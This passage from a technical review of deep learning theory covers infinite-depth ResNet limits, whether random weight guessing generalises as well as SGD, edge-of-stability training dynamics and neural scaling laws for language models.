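as the depth $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The average is over the weights of infinitely many hidden units, which start out Gaussian. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contributed to the proof. In response to a single prompt, it found the complete argument for dropping an earlier condition that $D$ must not grow faster than $M$.

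The new bound also reflects the data. It replaces the term $1/\sqrt D$ with

$$\min_{0\le r\le D}\left\{\Big(\sum_{j>r}\lambda_j\Big)^{1/2}+\sqrt{\frac rD}\right\}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are now the variances of the data along their main directions, from largest to smallest. If 20 directions contain nearly all of the variance, a signal of length 2,000 makes this term about 0.1, however many pixels the images have. But the theorem still covers only a bounded number of training steps, and its constant still depends on that number.

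### What a ResNet can learn and a kernel cannot

Both papers by Chaintron and colleagues study how closely a large ResNet follows an infinite one and don't address how well either network performs on new examples. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a result about performance on new examples for a much smaller network, with three layers and one residual connection.

They assumed that the correct outputs have the form

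$$H(x)=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x))$$

where $F$ is simple, $G$ is more complicated and $\alpha$ is small. For example, $F$ might compute two weighted sums of the $d$ input values, and $G$ might be a polynomial of degree 10 in those two sums. A kernel method doesn't know which two sums matter. It has to treat $G(F(x))$ as an arbitrary polynomial in all $d$ inputs, which has roughly $d^{10}$ coefficients. The ResNet's first layer can learn an approximation of $F$ and pass it on, so the second layer only has to learn a function of two numbers.

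Allen-Zhu and Li proved that SGD finds such a solution from $N$ examples, where $N$ grows only in proportion to $d$, with a squared error of about $\alpha^4$. They also proved that for some simple input distributions, and for at least 99% of the functions in a suitable class, no kernel method gets below an error of $\alpha^2$ even with about $N^5$ examples, where the exponent is half the degree of $G$. The layers have to learn at the same time, because if we trained the first layer alone and then froze it, the second might be unable to correct its errors.

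This explains how a ResNet could beat every kernel, including its own tangent kernel, but it is unclear whether it explains the gap on CIFAR-10. The theorem allows any distribution of inputs but makes a strong assumption about the form of the labels, which nobody has shown to hold for photographs. Allen-Zhu and Li offer only an analogy, in which $F$ accounts for the 85% of images that kernels classify correctly and $G$ for the other 11% that a ResNet gets right. The number of examples required by the guarantee contains a factor of $1/\alpha^8$, which is 100 million when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The result shows how the need for data grows with $d$, but it doesn't give a usable estimate for any particular dataset.

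### Are finite networks approximations of infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that a practical neural network is a rough and noisy version of an infinitely wide and deep one. In this view, width and depth work like the grid in a weather forecast, where a finer grid approximates the atmosphere's continuous equations better but requires more computation. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise.

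The hypothesis implies that being finite usually makes a network less accurate and that its only advantage is to save data, memory and computing time. Simon and colleagues say that refuting the hypothesis would require finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way. The effects of a finite learning rate, for example, don't count as a refutation. A finite learning rate can steer training towards flatter parts of the loss and sometimes improves generalisation, but for full-batch training, a penalty on curvature combined with very small steps has much the same effect.

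Some evidence supports this directly. In the Word2Vec experiment, finite networks approached the infinite one from below as they grew wider, and *Tensor Programs V* found that wider networks did better throughout training under μP. The rates that Chaintron and colleagues measured are also consistent with discretisation error.

However, the hypothesis depends on choosing the right limit. Finite networks with default scaling learn features, but the infinite-width limit of that scaling, the kernel limit, doesn't. The usual response is that the kernel limit was the wrong one to take. This seems correct, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if a finite ResNet turned out to be better than its $1/L$ limit, someone could propose the $1/\sqrt L$ limit instead. A fair test would require choosing the limit in advance.

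The amount of data causes a similar problem. An infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so this limit can't show how the error falls as engineers enlarge the model and the dataset together. Theorists can let both go to infinity with a fixed ratio between them, but the answer may then depend on the ratio.

### Non-linear in both the data and the weights

Real networks are non-linear in both their weights and their inputs, whereas deep linear networks are non-linear only in their weights and linearised networks only in their inputs. Theorists have solved some models that are non-linear in both, such as networks that learn a function of a few hidden directions in Gaussian data, two-layer networks whose units square their inputs, and simplified versions of the attention layers in transformers. In several of these models, feature learning provably needs fewer examples than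 any kernel method. But each model relies on its own assumptions about the data, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework has emerged.

The infinite-size limits for ResNets keep both kinds of non-linearity, and the resulting ODE is easier to analyse than the equations it replaced. But nobody can yet use the ODE to calculate what a network will have learned from a million photographs.

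For that, theorists would also need a mathematical description of the photographs. Simon and colleagues suspect that networks learn mostly from a small number of statistics of the data, but they leave open which statistics these are and whether they differ between architectures or change during training. The variances in the latest ResNet bound are one candidate, but they can't be sufficient, because a computer can generate random noise that has exactly the same variances and correlations as a collection of photographs but contains no recognisable objects.

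## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Some researchers have kept an ordinary network and replaced gradient descent with random guessing, whereas solvable models keep gradient descent and simplify the network. If networks found by guessing generalise as well as those trained by gradient descent, the optimiser can't explain much of that generalisation.

The usual replacement is guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. It picks at random among the networks that fit, so a typical result shows what the architecture and the data produce without an optimiser.

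The volume hypothesis predicts that guessing weights at random until some fit the training data will usually produce a network that generalises. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the settings that fit the training data fill some region of that space. According to the hypothesis, the settings that also generalise take up far more of the region than those that don't. SGD would then generalise because most of the settings it could end up with do. The bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020 also concerns this guessing procedure.

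### Sixteen digits and two thousand networks

Guess-and-check is extremely slow. If random networks did no better than coin tosses, fitting 32 images from two classes would take about four billion guesses, and each further image would double the number. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) therefore used tiny training sets in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and found that guessing gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

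They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and trained on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could overfit badly, since some weights label every training image correctly and get 10,000 test images wrong, but guessing didn't find such weights. Guessing easily beat linear classifiers and did better with wider networks.

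Chiang and colleagues, however, compared guessing with SGD only among networks of similar loss. Even after a network has labelled every training image correctly, its loss can keep falling as the correct class's lead over the others grows. They therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size and sorted the networks by loss before comparing them. In slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without this sorting, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

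In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) argued that SGD had also started from unsuitable weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by random guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guessing hardly changed.

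The loss function explains the difference. If the correct class leads by $m$, the gradient from that example is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is 0.38 for a lead of 0.5 but only about two billionths for a lead of 20. Large initial weights produce large leads, so SGD practically stops once every label is right, even if the boundary between the classes passes close to some training images. With smaller weights it continues and pushes the boundary away. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guessing, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number changes this network's scores but not its answers.

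Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing, which already fitted all the training images. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and the resulting networks were about as good as those trained from the usual starting weights. So the networks that SGD reaches are not typical of those that fit the training images.

Peleg and Hein also disputed the finding about width. Chiang and colleagues' rescaling depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, so it is a poor way to compare networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein rescaled by how sensitive each network's output was to its input, guessing got worse with width at a given loss. Because the choice of scale could reverse the result, they relied on average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

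By that measure, widening the network helped SGD but made little difference to guessing. It also didn't change the fraction of random networks that fitted the training data. Adding layers made guessing worse and SGD either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein found this pattern in a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their training sets had at most 32 images, so they don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

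Peleg and Hein seem to be right that SGD beats guessing in this setting. But changing only the initial weights raised its lead over guessing from 0.8 to 13.5 percentage points, so some of what they call the bias of SGD comes from the combination of SGD and the initial weights.

### From 30 images to 600

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images and ten classes by estimating what guessing would find without actually doing the guessing. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, which turns volumes into counts, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. This is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate $g(A,Q)$ of how many settings of the weights have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, and accepts a move to accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ with probability

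$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

After every step, the algorithm raises its estimate for the current pair of accuracies, so the walk becomes less likely to enter common pairs and more likely to enter rare ones. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, $g$ is accurate up to a constant factor. Among settings that fit all the training images, the test accuracy with the highest count is the one that guessing would almost certainly give. The largest of these calculations took nearly four weeks.

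These are the results for the smallest of their three convolutional networks, which has about 76,000 weights, on MNIST. The gradient method used all the training images at every step:

| Training images | Test accuracy, guessing | Test accuracy, gradient method | Lead of gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

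Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's advantage is largest when data are scarce and generally shrinks as the training set grows. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used a few dozen images at most, while Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and often found that typical fitting weights did as well as SGD or better. Similarly, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that typical fitting weights of a small network did much better than trained ones, and that their accuracy rose with depth.

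The trend is less clear than this summary suggests. Three networks, two datasets and two ways of computing gradients (on all the images or on small batches) give twelve comparisons. The gradient method's lead fell in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but rose in four between 300 and 600. The variation between runs was large enough to explain some of this. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table above, guessing makes 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient method at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. More data clearly improve guessing, but whether it catches up with the gradient method depends on the dataset and the measure. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

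### Matrix products that are very wide or very deep

Proofs can cover networks of any size, but only if the networks are simple. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which the learner tries to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, such as some of its entries. The learner's estimate is a product of weight matrices, possibly with a non-linear function between them. Guess-and-check draws the weight matrices at random until their product matches the measurements to a set precision.

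They proved that if the function $\phi$ between the matrices is anti-symmetric, meaning that $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, guessing gets worse as the product gets wider. In the limit it does no better than a learner that ignores the measurements. A two-layer product with $k$ hidden units shows why. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}a_{il}\,\phi(b_{lj})$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ are independent and symmetric about zero. Two entries in the same row share the weights $a_{il}$, and their covariance is

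$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\;\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(b)]\big)^2$$

For an anti-symmetric $\phi$, positive and negative values of $b$ cancel, so the covariance is zero. Entries in different rows are also uncorrelated. As $k$ grows, the entries approach a joint Gaussian distribution by the central limit theorem, and since they are uncorrelated, they are independent in the limit. This argument fails for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because its average is positive and the covariance is therefore not zero.

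Gradient descent can do better than random guessing in the same wide product. It tends to learn the strongest components first, as it does in deep linear networks, and so favours matrices with only a few components.

Depth has the opposite effect. In their second theorem, Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing approaches perfect recovery as the number of factors grows. For this result, they removed the non-linear function, normalised the weights so that the product neither explodes nor vanishes, and assumed that the true matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row).

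Each random factor stretches some directions more than others. As more factors are multiplied, the stretch in one direction grows exponentially relative to the others, so the product is close to rank one. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left. A wide two-layer product that matches these three entries could have almost any fourth entry, but a rank-one matrix must have 6. So if the measurements are enough to determine a rank-one matrix, almost every very deep product that fits them is close to correct.

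The theorem therefore doesn't show that depth helps guessing in general. If the true matrix had two equally strong components, a preference for rank one would hurt. Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts guessing on images is compatible with this because they used non-linear networks and photographs, and nobody has shown that random deep networks suit those labels.

### Counting copies of a small network

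Guessing can succeed even in a large network with non-linear functions if the target is simple enough. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assumed that a narrow "teacher" network $h^*$ gives the correct label for every input. The learner guesses the weights of a much wider network, choosing each from a finite set of values that includes zero.

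Let $P(h^*)$ be the probability that a random wide network computes the same function as the teacher. On average, the correct function turns up within $1/P(h^*)$ guesses, so guess-and-check effectively chooses from a list of about that many functions, which it drew without looking at the training data. A function with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so a bad function from a short list is unlikely to pass. With probability at least $1-p$, the error of the result is at most

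$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h^*)}+3\ln\frac{2}{p}}{n}$$

$P(h^*)$ is larger than one might expect, because a wide network can contain a copy of the teacher and ignore the rest of its units. Take 100 inputs, a teacher with 5 hidden units, a learner with 1,000, no biases, and four possible values for each weight. The learner computes the teacher's function if:

- 5 of its hidden units have the same 500 incoming weights and 5 outgoing weights as the teacher's;
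- the other 995 hidden units have outgoing weights of zero.

The construction fixes only 1,500 of the learner's 101,000 weights, and the rest can have any values. Therefore $P(h^*)\ge4^{-1500}$, and about 21,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counted every weight would require about 1.4 million examples.

Neither the learner nor the designer has to know the teacher's width or ask for a simple solution. Drawing weights uniformly gives simple functions more probability because more weight settings compute them. This resembles the soft preference that Wilson described, except that here it comes from the architecture, without an added penalty for complexity.

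Buzaglo and colleagues also worked out how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of real networks on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 with 25% error, the teacher could have only about 5% as many channels per layer, or 159,000 weights in total. They point out that nobody can currently check whether such a teacher exists, because training might fail to find it even if it exists.

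### Lifting a small network into many large ones

For deep networks, the counting argument requires weights from a finite set, because if weights can be any real numbers, the probability of matching a teacher's weights exactly is zero. In *Deep lifts* (October 2026), Madhow and Wang solved this problem for networks with any number of layers.

In their version, a learner of width $W$ and depth $D$ has weights between $-M$ and $M$, and its non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. The learner picks uniformly from all the weights that fit every training label to within a precision $\tau$. The assumption about the data is that some network of width $w$ and depth $d$, no larger than the learner, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$ on every possible input. Madhow and Wang proved that, with high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which the learner is off by more than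 $\tau$ is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. They also derived similar results for classification.

The first step of the proof is to pad the small network with extra layers that pass their input on, so that it has depth $D$. The next is to "lift" it to width $W$. In each layer of the large network, $w$ units carry the small network's signals, while the other $W-w$ units stay at zero. The weights then fall into three groups:

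- Weights between carrying units must be close to the small network's values, but not exactly equal to them.
- Weights from carrying units into the other units must be tiny, and the other units need strongly negative biases. Their inputs are then negative, so their outputs are zero.
- Weights out of the other units can have any value at all, because the network only ever multiplies them by zero.

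Apart from the biases and the input and output layers, the first two groups contain about $wWD$ weights out of a total of $W^2D$. Suppose each of these weights has to lie in a fraction $1/q$ of its full range. The lifted networks then fill about $q^{-wWD}$ of the whole space of weights, and all of them fit the training data. A network that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, so on average the bad networks that fit the data fill at most $e^{-tn}$ of the space. The probability that a random fitting network is bad is therefore at most about

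$$\frac{e^{-tn}}{q^{-wWD}}=e^{\,wWD\ln q\,-\,tn}$$

which is tiny once $tn$ is well above $wWD\ln q$. The depth $d$ enters through $\ln q$. A small change to a weight can grow as it passes through the layers, so a deeper small network generally requires narrower ranges. For small networks that are especially stable, the factor $d$ disappears.

For a small network with $w=10$ and $d=3$ inside a large one with $W=1{,}000$ and $D=50$, the product $wdWD$ is 1.5 million, while the large network has about 50 million weights. That product is far smaller than the VC dimension, which grows at least as fast as the number of weights times the depth, or 2.5 billion here. But an error below 0.1 would require more than 15 million examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, $M=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, Madhow and Wang's formula for the logarithmic factor raises this to about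 340 million, before a further constant that they don't compute. The small network has only about 340 weights, so a learner restricted to networks of that size would need far fewer examples.

Madhow and Wang also considered wrong labels. An adversary changes up to $m$ of the training labels by a bounded amount, and the learner has to fit these too, though the error still refers to the true function. The bound becomes about

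$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}$$

The proof adds to the small network a component that produces a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point and is zero at the other training points. Each of the $D$ layers handles about $m/D$ of the points, which takes about $m/D$ extra units of width. Replacing $w$ with $w+m/D$ in the original formula gives the new one. The learner need not contain anything like this component, which only has to exist for the volume calculation to work. The proof also requires a large enough $M$ and inputs that are not too close together.

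If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, they contribute about $Wd\epsilon$ to the bound, however many examples there are. In the network above, this contribution reaches 1 when one label in 3,000 is wrong, which makes the bound vacuous. The theorem shows that a random network can memorise some wrong labels and still generalise, but it doesn't explain why trained networks cope with much higher rates of label noise.

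### Whether the theorems conflict

It may seem contradictory that guessing falls to chance in wide products but generalises in wide networks. The theorems make different assumptions, though:

| Theorem | Non-linear function | Weights | Target | Result for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Anti-symmetric | Random, any real values | A matrix, from a fixed number of measurements | Falls to chance as width grows |
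| Alexander and colleagues, depth | None | Random, normalised | A rank-one matrix | Approaches perfect recovery as depth grows |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Any that sends 0 to 0 | A finite set of values | A narrower network of the same depth | Small error with enough examples |
| Madhow and Wang | Replaces negatives with zero | Uniform from $-M$ to $M$ | Close to a smaller network | Error of about $wdWD/n$ |

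The amount of data matters even more than the non-linear function. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity. If we do the same in Madhow and Wang's formula, the bound soon exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound also rises with the width of the learner and covers some anti-symmetric functions. So these results would be compatible even if they all concerned the same kind of network.

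The inputs also differ. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix acts like a separate input that has nothing in common with the others. Photographs share features, and a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so fitting some images provides information about others. Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound relies on an infinite-width approximation, but it limited the error on two-class MNIST to about 14%, far better than chance. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the networks barely changed the accuracy of guessing. The width theorem proves that guessing can fail where gradient descent succeeds, but it does not show that guessing will fail for image classifiers.

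### Dividing the credit

Under the volume hypothesis, generalisation depends on the data as well as the architecture, although the hypothesis is often presented as crediting the architecture. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on more than its weights and the training set. If we reversed the correct labels of all the images outside the training set, the weights that fit the training set would fill the same region, but those that had generalised best would now generalise worst. They therefore regard a preference for simple functions as the more basic explanation. Large volumes help only if the true function is one that the architecture favours, and each of the positive theorems assumes this in some form, whether as a rank-one matrix or a small network.

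The architecture also affects how much of the volume each function takes up, not just which functions the network can represent. Buzaglo and colleagues considered giving every unit an extra weight that multiplies its total input. This adds no new functions when the weights are real numbers, but it lets the network switch off a unit by setting that one weight to zero instead of all the unit's outgoing weights. Simple functions then take up a larger share of the volume, and the number of examples the bound requires falls from roughly the geometric mean of the two networks' sizes to little more than the size of the teacher.

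SGD's advantage over random guessing varied with the initial weights, the width and the number of examples, so no single percentage can describe how much of generalisation is due to SGD. The experiments show that randomly guessed networks that fit the training data often generalise much better than chance, and that well-tuned SGD usually improves on them when data are scarce.

Random guessing is easier to analyse than SGD because the order of the guesses doesn't matter, so a proof only has to compare volumes. To apply the same guarantees to SGD, a theorist would have to show that SGD lands in each part of the fitting region roughly in proportion to its volume, or that it favours the better parts. Peleg and Hein's results are evidence that SGD favours the better parts rather than following volume, but only for small networks and a few dozen images.

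## Regularities measured in real training runs

A few measurements of real training runs follow simple laws, even though nobody can calculate the weights that SGD will reach in a large network. Simon and colleagues compare these laws to those of Kepler and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and explained only later. The two best-studied laws describe the curvature of the loss during training and the fall in test loss as engineers add weights and data.

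### The largest stable learning rate

A network's sharpness at a given point in training is the largest curvature of its training loss in any direction the weights could move. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The best generalisation measure in Jiang and colleagues' tests was a different kind of sharpness.

Curvature limits the learning rate. Suppose there is a single weight $x$ and the loss is $\frac12Sx^2$, which has curvature $S$ everywhere. The gradient is $Sx$, so each step of gradient descent gives

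$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1-\eta S$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so $S$ must be below $2/\eta$. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At a curvature of 210, each step increases the distance by 10%, and after 50 steps the distance is 117 times its starting value.

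Proofs that gradient descent converges usually assume that the curvature of the loss stays below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because then every step lowers the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that this assumption fails in practice. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness (the curvature in the most curved direction) rose until it reached $2/\eta = 200$. The weights then swung back and forth along that direction, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

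The sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it, and the loss kept falling in the long run despite many short rises, whereas on a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped once it reached the new limit of 300. With momentum $\beta$ and learning rate $\eta$, the limit becomes $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

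They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. These were a ResNet and two versions of VGG, a convolutional architecture without residual connections. When they trained one of the VGGs with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. So for this network, the usual convergence proofs cover only learning rates that make training at least 50 times slower than it was at 0.16.

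### Why the oscillations do not grow for ever

Alex Damian and colleagues worked out an explanation, which they call self-stabilisation. A toy loss with two weights shows how it works:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,y\,x^2-c\,y$$

The loss has a valley along $x=0$, where its curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$. The positive constant $c$ makes training favour larger values of $y$, so the valley gets steeper. Each step of gradient descent makes the changes

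$$x\;\to\;(1-\eta y)\,x,\qquad y\;\to\;y+\eta\big(c-\tfrac12x^2\big)$$

While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by $\eta c$ at every step. Once $y$ passes $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. But $x$ affects $y$ only through $x^2$, so the effects of positive and negative $x$ don't cancel out, and $y$ starts to fall when $x^2$ exceeds $2c$. When $y$ drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

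The same thing happens in a real network if the weights are displaced by $x$ along the most curved direction $u$ from some central point $\bar w$. The gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\;\approx\;\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The second term changes sign with $x$ and causes the oscillation. The third has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Earlier theories of gradient descent usually stopped at the second term and so missed this effect.

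The oscillations are hard to follow exactly, because there are often several directions at the limit and they affect each other, sometimes chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled only the smooth path that remains after averaging the oscillations out. With one oscillating direction, this "central flow" is

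$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\Big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. They don't have to fit $\sigma^2$ to the data, because only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. In the toy model that value is $2c$. The last term acts as a penalty on curvature that nobody wrote into the training objective, so it is an implicit bias with an explicit formula.

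Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer trained on part of the CIFAR-10 image dataset with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second direction started to oscillate at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights and correctly predicted the size of the oscillations, while the path without a curvature penalty drifted away. The researchers also derived flows for RMSProp (Adam without momentum) and a simplified version. The flows for gradient descent and RMSProp matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical architectures. The RMSProp flows show that these optimisers move towards flatter regions, where they can take longer steps.

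This is probably the best description so far of how an optimiser moves through the weights of a realistic network, but its derivation is informal and relies on experiments for support. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed the same behaviour, but only in a simple function they constructed to show it. Before the oscillations begin, gradient descent stays close to the smooth path that infinitely small steps would take, but here too the proofs are weaker than the observations, because the proved limits on the distance between the two paths grow exponentially with training time.

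### What the curvature results leave out

Almost everyone trains large networks on a batch of the data at each step, rather than all of it. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and no known formula predicts it from the training settings, but higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower.

Other theorists model SGD as a smooth path with random noise. Simon and colleagues report that this explains why doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, while halving the number of steps, hardly changes SGD's path. For adaptive methods such as Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. But if the batch includes all the data, the noise disappears and these models predict a path without oscillations, whereas real training oscillates at the edge of stability. A theory of ordinary training would have to include both the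 noise and the oscillations.

It is also unclear why sharpness rises. In the 2021 experiments, it rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, so the cause seems to involve both the architecture and the data. In the infinitely wide kernel limit, sharpness doesn't rise at all. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues say nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

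The connection between sharpness and generalisation is equally uncertain. Keeping the curvature low sometimes improves test accuracy, and Simon and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. Sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises, because multiplying all the weights of a scale-invariant network by $c$ divides its sharpness by $c^2$ without changing its outputs. Zhang and Louis's two equivalent training schedules would therefore end with sharpnesses that differ by a factor of about 22,000.

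### Test loss as a power law

Scaling laws describe only the final loss, not the path training takes to reach it. Researchers have studied them most in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Engineers often use each piece of text only once, so the loss on every new batch is already a test loss. This leaves almost no generalisation gap to explain, and researchers instead ask how fast the test loss falls.

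For a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, a common formula is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to 240 training runs from the project behind DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla. They found $E=1.82$, $A=478$, $B=2{,}144$, $\alpha_N=0.347$ and $\alpha_D=0.367$. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives $1.82+0.36+0.35=2.53$. With ten times as many of both, it gives $1.82+0.16+0.15=2.13$.

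Engineers can therefore fit the formula to small runs and estimate the loss of a large one before starting it. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so they can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. As the budget increases, these exponents imply that model size and the amount of data should grow at roughly the same rate.

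But these predictions hold only within one family of architectures trained in a similar way, and even the exponents are hard to estimate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the squared error fell by a factor of six, and the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. In another set of models, leaving out $E$ changed the exponent by almost a factor of two. How weights are counted also matters. In their own two-layer transformers, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at similar rates when $N$ included the embedding table, but the best size grew about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale when it didn't.

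### Predicting an exponent from the text

Many theories derive the power law from other power laws in the data. For example, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from Zipf's law, which relates how often a word occurs to its rank by frequency. The derivation gives conditions under which a scaling law follows, but a fuller theory is needed to determine the values of the exponents.

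Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the exponent for data from two properties of the text. Their argument has three steps:

- Tokens that are further apart are less correlated. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$.
- A sample of $D$ tokens contains random noise of about $1/\sqrt D$, so a model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than that. This limits the model to the last $n^*$ tokens, where $n^*$ grows as $D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
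- Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$.

If the model quickly learns to use all the tokens within its range, the loss above the limit falls as

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma}=D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$ give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text then extends the usable range by a factor of 3.7 and removes about a third of the excess loss. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the loss curves of GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch, and the TinyStories prediction was also compatible with the curves of LLaMA-style transformers.

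This is impressive because the formula has no free parameters to adjust to the loss curves. But the prediction isn't made entirely before training, because Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. There are too many possible contexts to estimate it by counting. They obtained consistent values from several architectures, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

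The formula's accuracy depends on the architecture, because the formula assumes that the model learns quickly within its range. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. They tested it experimentally in their transformers but did not derive it. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks do better than the formula predicts. The tests covered ranges of only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

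### The same data with different learners

Barkeshli and colleagues questioned whether the data need to contain power laws at all. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point on a network of 8,192 points and the next is a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network nor the walks contained any power laws, but the loss still followed one. They then used increasingly realistic text, including text generated by a model that looks only at the previous token and text generated by small transformers:

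| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a previous-token model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
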